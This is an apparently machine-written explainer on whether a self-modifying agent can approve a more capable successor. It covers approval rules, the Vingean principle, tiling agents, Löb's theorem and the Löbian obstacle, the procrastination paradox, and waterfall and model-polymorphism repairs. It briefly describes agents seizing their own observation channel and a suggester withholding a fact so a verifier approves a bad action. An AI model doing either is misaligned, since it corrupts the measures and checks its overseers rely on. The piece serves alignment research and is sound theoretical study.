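# Can a self-modifying agent replace itself with a more capable expected-utility maximiser?

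## What the agent has to decide

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions to bring about outcomes it ranks higher. A self-modifying agent can also change the procedure by which it chooses, for example by adding memory, adopting a faster search method or rewriting all of its code. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) credit the statistician I. J. Good with observing in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve itself might start a feedback loop in which each version builds a better one.

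On every turn of such a loop, the agent must accept or refuse a candidate successor that would act in its place from then on. The condition it checks before accepting is its approval rule. The question is whether any approval rule lets an agent accept a successor that is better than itself at getting what the agent wants, and if so, on what grounds.

### Policies and expected utility

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write it as a function from observations to actions, and count the agent's memory as part of what it observes. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, and adds the results.

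A delivery agent might have ten parcels to send and a utility equal to the number that arrive on time. It thinks the north road is open with probability 0.8. If that road is closed, no parcels sent that way will arrive on time. The south road is always open but slow, so only seven parcels would arrive on time.

North road: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8  
South road: 1.0 × 7 = 7

An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it takes the north road. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. If the north road is actually open only half the time, the van delivers five parcels on average, but the agent has still maximised expected utility because it calculated correctly from its inaccurate beliefs.

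An agent may be able to replace itself with a better maximiser that has the same goal. An agent with perfect beliefs and unlimited computing power would have no use for better ways of thinking, but Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world and made of parts. Its thinking may therefore fall short of what its goals require, and it can rebuild itself. Its thinking can fall short even when it has all the relevant observations. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a reasoner knows exactly which elaborate contraption is inside a box but does not know where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complex to work through. More computing power would change the reasoner's probabilities without any new observations.

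### Rewriting oneself as handing over

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models self-modification by giving each action two parts. One part affects the environment, and the other names the policy the agent will follow at the next step. An agent that leaves itself unchanged has therefore also made a choice, since it has named its present policy again. An ordinary agent, which cannot change itself, is the special case where only one policy is available.

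The agent is always choosing what acts next, and it makes little difference whether that is the same machine with new code or a new machine. Demski and Garrabrant reach the same view by a different argument. To an agent that is part of the world, its future self is another part of the environment, and they see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals unchanged. In practice, they note, anyone building a separate agent more directly faces the task of giving it the right goals, which they call value loading. The problem of the more capable successor assumes this task is done and the candidate already has the original's utility function.

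An agent that can rewrite any part of itself could rewrite its utility function, but it would judge that change by its current utility function. Suppose the delivery agent considers becoming an agent that counts parcels dispatched instead of parcels delivered. The altered agent would score well on its own measure even if it sent vans up closed roads, but the original agent makes the decision and rejects the change because it foresees fewer deliveries. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves, within its formal model, that an agent which judges changes in this way, and changes itself only for a strict gain, will alter neither its utility function nor the rate at which it discounts later outcomes. This result depends on nobody outside rewarding the agent for changing its goals. The agent would accept the change if someone offered enough extra deliveries in return to outweigh the expected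 loss.

A simpler reason to keep the goal fixed is that "more capable" compares two agents by the same measure, so a successor that achieves more of something else is not more capable in this sense. The successor may differ in everything that serves the goal, including its beliefs, its computing power and its way of searching for plans. This allows more changes than the policy-modification model of *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, in which the agent's beliefs stay fixed along with its utility function.

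### Better by which standard?

A successor is strictly more capable if it has the same utility function and achieves more utility. This definition needs a standard for comparing how much utility each agent achieves, and there are at least three candidates.

By one standard, the successor is better if the original calculates, from its current beliefs, that handing over has higher expected utility than carrying on. An agent can apply this standard directly, since it requires only what the agent already believes. Its weakness is that those beliefs may be the ones that need replacing.

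Another is an outside measure of value, in which someone other than the original agent sets the probabilities. These might be the true frequencies of the problems the agent will meet, if someone knows them, or a conventional weighting over many possible environments. The best-known such weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 set out a prediction problem that covers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Marcus Hutter later used this weighting to define AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg then used it to grade other agents, which Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe as turning AIXI "inside-out". Soares and Fallenstein consider the resulting score the right type of measure, but flawed. It treats the agent as separate from its environment, and because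 it rewards agents for what they observe, an agent may score highly by seizing control of its own observation channel. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers define their best self-improving agent only relative to a chosen family of agents and environments and a time horizon. Any outside measure involves some such choice, and a different choice can change which agent ranks highest.

The strictest standard is dominance, which requires the successor to do at least as well as the original in every decision problem and better in some. This standard needs no probabilities over problems, but it must restrict which problems count. Otherwise no successor would ever dominate, since one can always invent an environment that penalises an agent for being the successor. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorems as unfair, giving the example of an environment that punishes agents for being written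 in one programming language rather than another.

These standards can conflict. Suppose the delivery agent has short jobs of 10 parcels and long jobs of 100. Successor B has a powerful planner that is slow to start, so it delivers one parcel fewer on each short job. Successor C uses the old planner for short jobs and the powerful one for long jobs.

| Parcels on time | Short job | Long job | Average if 1% of jobs are long | Average if 50% are long |
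|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 40 | 10.3 | 25 |
| Successor B | 9 | 90 | 9.81 | 49.5 |
| Successor C | 10 | 90 | 10.8 | 50 |

Suppose the original agent believes that one job in a hundred is long, when in fact half are. It estimates that B would do worse than itself and refuses to hand over, but at the true frequencies B would have delivered nearly twice as many parcels. A dominance test would reject B whatever the frequencies, because B does worse on short jobs. If the original instead expects half the jobs to be long when almost none are, it hands over to B, which delivers about half a parcel less per job than the original would have.

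C dominates the original, but the original does not have the table and has to estimate what C would do. If it sees an even chance that C's unfamiliar code will hang and deliver nothing, it values C at half of 10.8, or 5.4, and turns down a successor that is never worse than itself. If it were certain that C dominates, it could not rank C below itself, however wrong it was about the mix of jobs, but that certainty is hard to get.

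### The Vingean principle

An agent cannot, in general, evaluate a successor that is better at deciding by working out what the successor would do in each situation that might arise and how things would turn out. If the original could compute the successor's choice in any situation, in the time it has for acting, it could make that choice itself. It would then match the successor choice for choice, and the successor would not be the better decider. As Soares and Fallenstein say of a parent agent that could check every move in advance, its successor "would not in any way be smarter".

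Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates the point with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers wanted a machine that played better than they did, so they had to give up the ability to predict its moves unaided.

A commenter on that page objects that one could run Deep Blue's program by hand, on paper, and so predict every move. In principle one could, but it would take longer than any chess clock allows, and the argument concerns only predictions that arrive in time to be useful. An original with unlimited time would already have its successor's ability and would have no reason to build it. Arbital also limits the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, two perfect players can predict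 each other without either playing worse. The argument also doesn't cover better equipment, since a successor that differs from the original only in having a faster van may be entirely predictable and still deliver more.

Within those limits, an agent that is to accept a successor that makes better decisions must be able to trust it without predicting its particular actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to foresee what a smarter mind will do. The principle rules out backward induction, the textbook method of solving a problem from its last step to its first, as the general way to judge a successor, because that method settles every later choice before the present one.

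An agent can know a good deal about its successor without being able to predict the successor's exact actions. Deep Blue's programmers could not name its next move, but they knew by what criterion it chose moves, and the stronger they thought it was, the more confident they could be that it would win. Demski and Garrabrant give a more ordinary example, a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step and trusts a later self to manage the rest. In formal work, the original agent may therefore argue that any action the successor takes will have passed a certain test, but the argument may not rely on a list of those actions.

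### Staying, copying and improving

Much of the literature on successors uses the term "tiling". *Tiling agents theory* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes this as the theory of self-modifying agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like tiles repeating across a plane. Under the more exact definitions of Demski and colleagues, an earlier agent trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later agent when given the opportunity, and a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them.

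The wiki entry *Tiling agents* describes an agent creating "similar or slightly better versions of itself". This combines three questions that have different answers: whether the agent wants to stay as it is, whether it may accept an exact copy of itself, and whether it may accept something better.

An agent may be able to approve altered successors but not its unaltered self. *Vingean Reflection*, a write-up of open problems from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes "waterfall" agents, which act only on what they can prove safe. Such an agent will approve an endless line of successors, each slightly altered, but it cannot approve itself unaltered, so it wants to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code. The write-up contrasts this with a design called model polymorphism, in which an agent can trust its exact, unaltered self with later decisions. However,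 if that agent sees a copy of itself solve the problem it now faces, it cannot simply adopt the copy's answer. The fact that agents of either design trust some successors does not show that they could recognise an improvement.

An agent's wish to stay unchanged is weak evidence that it is well designed. The delivery agent that wrongly turned down C did not want to change either, and if C is the only change on offer, that agent meets the definition of trust in its future self. Demski and colleagues note that any claim of trust is relative to a stated space of possible modifications. If that space contains only worse agents, choosing to stay unchanged is easy and shows little about the agent's design. If it contains agents with the same goal and more computing power, a well-designed agent should often want to become one of them.

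Tiling is still compatible with improvement, because the successor need not be the same machine. Demski and colleagues look for tiling in an abstract description of an agent's architecture, which leaves out details such as its hardware, provided the hardware runs the software faithfully. A goal and an approval rule could likewise pass from successor to successor while computing power grew at each step. Demski and Garrabrant treat building a more intelligent successor that remains trustworthy as a harder version of the tiling problem, and this version is the one that matters for a self-improving maximiser. The most cautious approval rule, which requires the successor to choose as the original would, is hard to reconcile with this aim, since a better decision-maker improves on the original only in cases where it chooses differently.

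## Requiring the successor to choose as the original would

The simplest approval rule is the same-choice rule, under which an agent accepts a successor only if the successor would make the same choice as the agent in every situation. If π is the original's policy and π′ the successor's, the rule requires π′(o) = π(o) for every observation o.

An even stricter rule would accept only a successor with identical source code. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), an online post about programs that accept or refuse successors, lists this rule and dismisses it as "too sensitive to implementation details". Renaming a variable changes the code but not the agent's choices, so an agent that requires identical code will reject harmless rewrites that the same-choice rule would accept.

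### Equal choices have equal worth

If two policies agree in every situation, they lead to the same actions, and so to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Their expected utilities are therefore equal:

E[u | π′] = E[u | π]

If the successor must choose as the original would, its choices are exactly as good as the original's. A long line of successors brings no improvement either, because if each one chooses as its predecessor would, the hundredth still chooses as the original would.

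The equation relies on Policy Fairness, which is Demski and colleagues' term for the assumption that only behaviour affects utility. In their example, a robot can modify its circuits with a soldering iron, or pretend to do so in a way that no onlooker could detect. If the pretending robot then acts exactly as the modified robot would have, the two have the same effective policy. Under Policy Fairness they therefore have the same expected utility, even though their circuits differ.

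Under the same-choice rule, a successor can still improve without changing its choices. It might pick the same route using less electricity or memory, or in one second instead of five minutes. For the delivery agent, the saved minutes could matter a great deal, since vans that leave earlier deliver more parcels on time. Strictly speaking, such a gain violates Policy Fairness, because two agents with the same policy achieve different amounts. In that model, a policy only matches observations with actions and doesn't include how long the agent takes to choose.

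Speed is harder to separate from choice when there is a deadline. A chess program that searches until its time runs out will search further on a faster machine, and will sometimes find a different move. The same-choice rule requires it to play the old move anyway, so it can use the extra speed only to finish early. The commenter on Arbital who proposed running Deep Blue by hand doubts that the program is more competent than a person, and suggests that it merely explores possible moves faster. Even if that is right, a faster player makes better moves against the clock, and the same-choice rule excludes those moves.

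### Learning under a fixed policy

An agent can get better at its job without changing its policy, because the policy's input includes the agent's memory. The delivery agent might send vans north in its first week and south in its tenth, after learning that the north road floods. A successor with the same policy would make the same switch, so the same-choice rule allows performance to improve with experience. But the original would have learned the same thing from the same floods, so the handover doesn't add to the improvement.

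An agent bound by the same-choice rule can't use a handover to improve how it learns. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 announcement of a draft paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, one commenter wanted an agent that expects to change its beliefs as evidence comes in, and that can also notice when it isn't changing them "in quite the right way" and make a small correction. If that correction would change even one choice, the agent must refuse the corrected successor.

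How much the rule excludes also depends on where one draws the line between an agent's policy and its memory. Commenters in the same discussion compared a calculator with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Both have fixed rules, but a calculator only applies them to new numbers, while a universal machine uses them to run whatever program is on its tape. An agent built like the universal machine could write a better planner into its memory without formally changing its policy. The same-choice rule would allow this, but it would equally allow a worse planner. If the policy is just to run whatever program is in memory, the original can infer almost nothing about how a successor will behave from the fact that it has the same policy.

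### Permitting more than one action

The subset rule is weaker than the same-choice rule. In each situation, the successor may take any action the original would permit, including the one the original would choose itself. The same-choice rule is the special case in which the original always permits only one action.

Suppose an agent faces four options, A, B, C and D, worth 2, 5, 7 and 10. It has time to compare only A and B, so it takes B. It also has a quicker test that shows whether an option is worth at least 4. A fails this test and B and C pass, but the agent does not understand D well enough to test it. A candidate successor can rank all four options correctly.

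| Approval rule | Options the successor may take | Successor's choice | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-choice rule | B | B, worth 5 | 0 |
| Subset rule | B, C | C, worth 7 | 2 |
| Neither rule | A, B, C, D | D, worth 10 | 5 |

Under the subset rule, the successor gains 2 because it can tell that C is better than B, whereas the original can tell only that C is good enough. It can't gain the other 3, because the original can't recognise D as a good option.

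The gain of 2 depends on the test being rough. If the original could quickly establish that C is worth at least 6, it would know that C beats B and would choose C without a successor. The successor, still barred from D, would then do no better.

A rough test also gives a weak guarantee. It ensures that the successor gets at least 4, which is less than the 5 the original gets on its own. If C were worth only 4.5, it would still pass, and a careless successor could take it and do worse than the original. The subset rule therefore only limits how badly a successor can choose. The original needs another reason to believe that the successor will choose well among the permitted actions.

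The subset rule gives up much less when good actions are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose the delivery agent must visit ten addresses, which it can do in 3,628,800 different orders. If measuring a route takes one second, measuring all of them would take 42 days. A successor might find the shortest route in a second. The original could never have found that route in time, but it could confirm in a second that the route was short enough to permit, so the rule would give up almost nothing. The rule gives up much more in cases like option D, where the original could not recognise a good action even when shown one.

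The original can build the test into the successor instead of checking each action itself. The tiling paper of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explores a design like this, in which one component suggests actions with proofs that they are acceptable, and another verifies the proofs. Later agents can change the suggester freely as long as the verifier stays intact. If the suggester is poor, none of its suggestions pass and the agent does nothing. However, according to a comment in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, this separation fails for expected-utility agents, because in probabilistic reasoning a new fact can overturn a conclusion that was sound without it. A suggester could therefore get a bad action approved by withholding the fact that counts against it.

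### Reasons to keep behaviour that someone has checked

The main reason for such caution is that an agent may modify itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of ruining the agent, the chance that at least one of a hundred rewrites does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The announcement of the tiling paper argues that the total risk of catastrophe should not grow this way with every modification. It concludes that average scores on test problems are the wrong evidence for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the agent's goals. A successor can score well on average and still have a rare, fatal fault. The steps of a mathematical proof carry no such risk, provided that its axioms are true.

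The same-choice rule lets engineers rely on a proof instead of repeating tests. Suppose they have watched the delivery agent for years and are satisfied with how it behaves. If someone proves that a new version gives the same output for every input, everything the engineers learned about the old version's choices applies to the new one. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always agree, but programmers can often prove it for a particular rewrite, such as replacing a slow sorting method with a fast one, without predicting the output for any particular input. The same-choice rule allows the full gain from upgrades like this, or from storing the same records in less space.

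A rule against changing its choices can also protect an agent from its own errors. A commenter in the 2013 discussion imagines an AI that mistakenly concludes it should overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi. If the AI cannot modify itself, the mistake does no harm. The commenter concedes that the restrictions that stop an AI from breaking itself might also stop it from being "really smart".

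These considerations support caution in general more firmly than they support the same-choice rule. Accumulating risk is a reason to prefer proof to testing, but one can also prove weaker properties, such as that a successor will take only permitted actions. Matching the original's choices exactly also preserves its mistakes. If the original turns down a successor that would have delivered more parcels, every later agent that chooses as it does will turn that successor down too. The rule suits an agent that already chooses well but has slow or expensive equipment, not one that needs to choose better.

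### What the original would choose with more time

A defender of the same-choice rule could answer the four-option example by reading "would choose" as "would choose after enough thought". The original takes B only because it runs out of time. With more time it would rank all four options and take D, so a successor that takes D satisfies the rule. On this idealised reading the successor gains the full 5, and the rule no longer limits improvement.

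On this reading, a fair comparison must give the imagined original the same evidence and computing time as the successor. The delivery agent in the earlier example thinks the north road is open with probability 0.8. An original that knew the true state of the road would go north when the road was open and south when it was closed, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 parcels. No successor without a road report could match those choices, however well it reasoned.

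More time also doesn't correct every kind of error. An agent that wrongly believes only one job in a hundred is long could calculate for another year and still refuse the planner built for long jobs. It would need more observations, or a better way of learning from those it has. *Vingean Reflection* distinguishes how an agent thinks now from how it wants thinking to be done, and calls the agent reflectively stable if the two match. When they differ, "what the original would choose after more thought" could mean after more of its present thinking or after thinking done in the way it would prefer, and a successor might satisfy only one of these.

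Even with these details settled, the idealised reading makes the successor harder to check. The original would have to compare the successor's choice with one that it has not yet had time to work out, whereas under the ordinary same-choice rule it can, at least in principle, work out its own choice in a situation and compare the two.

The original would have to trust the successor because of its aims and methods, as Deep Blue's programmers trusted a program whose moves they couldn't predict. *Vingean Reflection* applies the same point to an agent's own future thoughts. A chess player wouldn't spend another minute thinking if it expected to use that minute trying to lose. The original can't tell what its successor would be aiming for from the requirement that it choose "as I would choose with more time".

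Demski and colleagues suggest a more exact way to include extra thinking in the definition of a policy. Longer thinking can change beliefs without any new observation, so they define a policy as a function from the agent's full list of beliefs, rather than its observations, to actions. A successor with more computing power could then have the same policy as the original and still act better, because it would reach well-considered beliefs sooner. A similar idea is a family of agents that share one goal but have increasing resources.

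Under this definition, the original might confirm that the successor uses the same function, but it would still struggle to compare their choices. Demski and colleagues work with logical inductors, procedures whose probabilities for mathematical claims improve the longer they run. At any moment, a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of those probabilities would be far longer than any of the sentences it covered. The inductor therefore has no probability for a full description of its own beliefs, or of a successor's larger belief state. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that extends the probabilities to such long sentences. Demski and colleagues think this solves the problem of size, though they say other problems remain. The original would then have probabilities for belief states that it can't yet reach, but it still wouldn't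 have a list of the successor's choices to compare with its own.

### Restrictions that every successor inherits

In an online exchange about the tiling paper, a reader proposed that a successor be allowed to take only actions it has proved safe in a fixed formal theory T, and to build only agents subject to the same restrictions. The discussion also covered the objection that no agent in the series could then improve its fundamental logic, and whether this drawback was too severe.

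The proposal is a subset rule that extends through all later generations. It needs the clause about building agents because, in the four-option example, a successor that recognised D as the best option could otherwise obey the rule in its own actions and build another agent, not bound by the rule, to take D. With the clause, no later agent can take D, even once every agent in the line can see that it is the best option. The proposal also keeps to the setting in which *Tiling agents* describes trust by proof, where all the agents share the same axioms.

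This drawback is limited because the rule restricts what later agents may act on but leaves them free to think in other ways. A later agent could use a stronger theory to look for promising plans, then carry out any that T also proves safe. It would lose only the plans that the stronger theory can prove safe and T cannot.

Mathematicians know of statements that separate a theory from a stronger one in this way. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching creature, which grows new heads according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of cuts. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of each particular height, but it can't prove the general statement that covers every height. A stronger theory that also assumes Peano arithmetic's proofs are sound can prove the general statement. An agent restricted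 to Peano arithmetic could safely play against a hydra of known height, but it could not justify a plan that depended on beating hydras of every height.

A delivery agent may never need a plan like that to choose a road. It is more likely to need a general statement when it approves a successor, because it must vouch, without seeing the proofs, for every action the successor might later prove safe.

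## Requiring a proof that the successor is safe

An agent can trust a successor without comparing their choices if it knows what condition the successor's actions will meet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 tiling paper bases an approval rule on this idea. The agent reasons in a formal theory T (a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems) and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It accepts a successor if it can prove that building the successor is safe, using the fact that the successor will also act only on proofs of safety.

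Suppose the delivery agent calls an action safe if it will never cause a parcel to be lost. A successor with a better planner may find routes that the agent would never have found, and prove them safe with arguments that the agent has never seen. The rule lets the successor use these routes. In the four-option example, the successor could take D, which the original could not test, if it proved D safe. However, the rule ensures only safety, and a successor too weak to find any proofs would also be safe because it would never send a parcel.

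### The argument for trusting a successor

Call the original A1 and its successor A2, and suppose that both use T. Before building A2, A1 must prove in T that doing so is safe. The natural argument has four steps:

1. A2 takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. So whatever action A2 takes, T proves that the action is safe.
3. Whatever T proves is true, so the action really is safe.
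4. So no parcel will be lost whatever A2 does, and building A2 is safe.

A1 can establish step 1 by reading A2's code, and step 2 follows from it. Step 3 is difficult because it is a claim about T that A1 has to prove using only T. The engineers who built A1 relied on the same claim when they concluded that A1 was safe, but they could trust T without a proof.

A1 needs step 3 because, by the Vingean principle, it cannot count on knowing A2's action or having the proof in advance. It therefore needs a general statement that covers proofs nobody has found yet. If A1 knew the action and had the proof, it could check the proof line by line instead.

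### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this general statement out. It applies to any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

If T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T proves φ.

T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only if T already proves φ. The derivation uses a self-referential sentence ψ that means, in effect, "if this sentence is provable in T, then φ". Kurt Gödel's methods show how to write such a sentence in arithmetic. Let □φ mean "φ is provable in T", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

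1. If ψ is provable, then T also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can reproduce. From ψ and □ψ together, T proves φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Combining this with □φ → φ, T proves □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is what ψ says, so T has now proved ψ.
4. T can check that proof, so it proves □ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then "if φ is provable, then φ" means that T is consistent. The theorem then implies Gödel's earlier result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

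To complete the argument for A2, A1 would need T to prove, for every action, "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every action safe, including driving the vans into a river, so the approval rule would allow any action. If T does not prove every action safe, A1 cannot complete step 3 and has to refuse A2. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

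The obstacle also arises for agents that compare actions by expected utility instead of pursuing a goal that is either met or missed. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent with a default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent departs from the default only if it can prove that another action has at least as much expected utility. To approve a successor of the same design, it must prove that the successor's default is no worse than its own, and that the successor's actual choices are no worse than the successor's default. The argument for the second claim again assumes that whatever T proves is true. If that assumption is added to T as an axiom, T proves that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst possible policy.

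How much this matters outside formal logic is debatable. The announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* concedes that first-order logic, the formal language of the tiling paper, fits most real environments poorly. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used it because logicians already had good tools for reasoning about proofs in it. A commenter replied that there are so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any one of them will probably prove irrelevant. Fallenstein and Soares give a reason to care: a successor's source code is a natural subject for formal logic, even if the outside world is not. An agent that wants very high confidence in a property of that code will probably want a proof.

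### Successors with weaker logic

Löb's theorem allows a theory to prove that a weaker theory's theorems are true. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same for T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can complete the safety proof for a successor that uses T6, since T7 has axioms stating that whatever T6 proves is true. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, such an agent can rewrite itself seven times. It then uses T0 and cannot justify another rewrite in the same way.

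Each successor in this line has less deductive power than its parent. It may still be more capable overall, because a faster planner may find many proofs in T6 that its parent never had time to find in T7. But it loses plans like the one to beat hydras of every height. The loss is greater at the end of the line, because an agent that has reached T0 must refuse every further successor of this design, however good its planner.

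Carrying on unchanged is no easier for the agent to justify, since it amounts to accepting a successor with the same theory. The workshop write-up *Vingean Reflection* describes an extreme result of this, which it calls the AI suicide problem, where most agents with a strict requirement to prove safety would want to destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will be safe in future.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than not rewriting. Fallenstein and Soares find that the machine cannot verify a new version that uses the same theory. It also cannot prove that any change is strictly better than staying as it is. Because it cannot prove its own theory consistent, it cannot rule out that its present version will one day use a contradiction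 to "prove" some policy acceptable, and that policy might happen to be the best one possible.

### Putting a task off forever

An agent that could fully trust successors with its own logic would face a different problem. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and does not mind when. Each day it can either press the button or do nothing, in which case it wakes up the next day in exactly the same situation. It reasons as follows:

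- If I do nothing today, then tomorrow I will either press the button or have a valid argument that it will be pressed later.
- My arguments are sound, so in either case the button will be pressed.
- So I can safely do nothing today.

The agent reasons the same way on each following day, so neither it nor any successor ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. Each day's argument relies on the argument the agent will make the next day. A deadline would remove the problem, because on the last day the agent would have no successor to leave the task to.

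Fallenstein and Soares observe that an agent restricted to ZFC escapes the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. The agent cannot prove that its later self's arguments are sound, so it has to press the button itself. Any method of restoring trust between successors must therefore avoid bringing back the paradox. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not guarantee this. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed such a system to get around the obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it suffers from the paradox in nearly the same form.

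### Marcello's waterfall

The sequence from T7 to T0 ends because it has a lowest theory. Marcello Herreshoff's repair, known as Marcello's waterfall, is an infinite descending sequence in which each theory proves that the next can be trusted. Each theory is weaker than the one before, but none falls below a fixed minimum strength. An agent can therefore approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on indefinitely.

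The original waterfall is subject to the procrastination paradox. According to *Vingean Reflection*, its agents believe that their later selves will achieve the goal, so they are willing to put it off forever. A modified version, the consistency waterfall, avoids this by limiting the matters on which each agent trusts its successor.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a result of this kind, which Fallenstein had proved in 2013. It involves an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths. Each theory proves that the next is right whenever it proves a statement of the form "for every time t, a certain condition holds up to t", where a computer can check the condition for any given t. "On every day, no parcel has yet been lost" has this form if the environment is computable. If the statement were false, a parcel would be lost on some particular day, and a finite calculation would show this.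 Any theory in the sequence could reproduce that calculation and so refute the statement. A theory that also proved the statement would be inconsistent. An agent can therefore trust a successor's theory on such statements if it knows that the theory is consistent.

No finite calculation can refute the statement "Someone will press the button eventually", because the button could always be pressed later. The agent therefore has no general ground for trusting its successor's proof of the statement, and cannot use that proof to justify waiting.

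An infinite sequence of theories can be built in which each proves the next consistent, even though a countdown in whole numbers must stop. One construction counts down from the code number of the first contradiction in ZFC, which does not exist if ZFC is consistent. Level 0 is Peano arithmetic, and each higher level adds to Peano arithmetic the statement that the level below is consistent. The nth theory in the sequence is then Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if the first contradiction in ZFC has code number m, the theory at level m − n is consistent".

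The nth theory can prove the next one consistent by considering two cases. If ZFC is consistent, so is the next theory, because ZFC proves all of that theory's axioms. If ZFC contains a contradiction, with code m, then level m − n is consistent by the axiom, and that level is strong enough to prove everything the next theory assumes. The nth theory must also prove that the countdown has not run out, which it can do by checking the finitely many code numbers up to that point. If ZFC is in fact consistent, there is no m, and the countdown never runs out.

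Fallenstein and Soares show that statements about every time t can also express comparisons of long-run utility, if later days count for less. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 each day, and the days have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If a new plan has earned 0.25 in weighted terms after three days, it can earn at most another 0.125, for a total of 0.375. If the default would already have earned 0.5, the new plan is certainly worse. Whenever a new plan is worse than the default, some finite calculation like this will show it.

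A waterfall agent still cannot approve its unaltered self, because each theory in the line vouches only for a weaker one.

### Model polymorphism

The other repair lets every agent in the line use the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called it parametric polymorphism, and a later version has the name model polymorphism. It adds to T a symbol κ that stands for a whole number without saying which. A simple version shows how it works. T contains this trust axiom for every statement φ about κ:

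If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

An agent takes an action only if it can prove that no parcel will be lost for κ days, counting from today. Suppose A1 is considering handing over to A2, which starts tomorrow and uses the same T and the same test.

1. Whatever A2 does tomorrow, it will have a proof in T that no parcel will be lost for κ days from tomorrow.
2. By the trust axiom, A1 may conclude that no parcel will be lost for κ − 1 days from tomorrow.
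3. A1 can prove directly that no parcel will be lost today. Today and the following κ − 1 days make κ days.
4. If κ is 0, there are no days to cover and nothing to prove.

A1 can therefore accept A2, and A2 can accept A3 by the same argument. The theory does not get weaker from one agent to the next. A proof that leaves κ unspecified covers every value of κ, so it covers every day.

Löb's theorem does not apply here because the trust axiom leads from a proof of φ(κ) to φ(κ − 1), not to φ(κ) itself. One can show by induction, from outside T, that the axiom does not lead T to prove anything false. When κ is 0, the axiom has no effect, so everything T proves is true for κ = 0. The axiom is then true when κ is 1, because in that case it means only that what T proves holds for 0. So everything T proves is also true for κ = 1, and the same reasoning applies to every larger number.

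The parameter κ measures how far an agent trusts its own logic, not how capable the agent is. A slow agent and a fast one can use the same theory with the same κ, and raising κ gives neither of them more memory or a better planner. κ is unrelated to the parameter in a family of agents with one goal and growing resources.

The case κ = 0 also blocks the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent must prove that someone will press the button within κ days after today. If κ is more than 0, it might argue that its successor will press it. But the proof must also work for κ = 0, which requires the button to be pressed today, so the agent has to press it. This simple version of the requirement would also rule out waiting for a good reason, for instance because the button is out of reach until tomorrow.

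In model polymorphism, κ picks out a model, a mathematical structure in which the theory's statements are true or false. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs. They assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the standard axioms cannot prove it exists. They also showed how to extend the principle to model polymorphism by assuming an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals. The team had not built a prototype agent by 2019, but Kumar said in an article from the Future of Life Institute (2019) that they had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype would require.

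The trust axiom also explains why such an agent cannot adopt an exact copy's answer to its present problem. The copy has a proof of safety for κ days from today, but the agent may infer from this only that it is safe for κ − 1 days, one day less than it needs. *Vingean Reflection* reports Yudkowsky's objection that such an agent trusts its later selves only because they are later.

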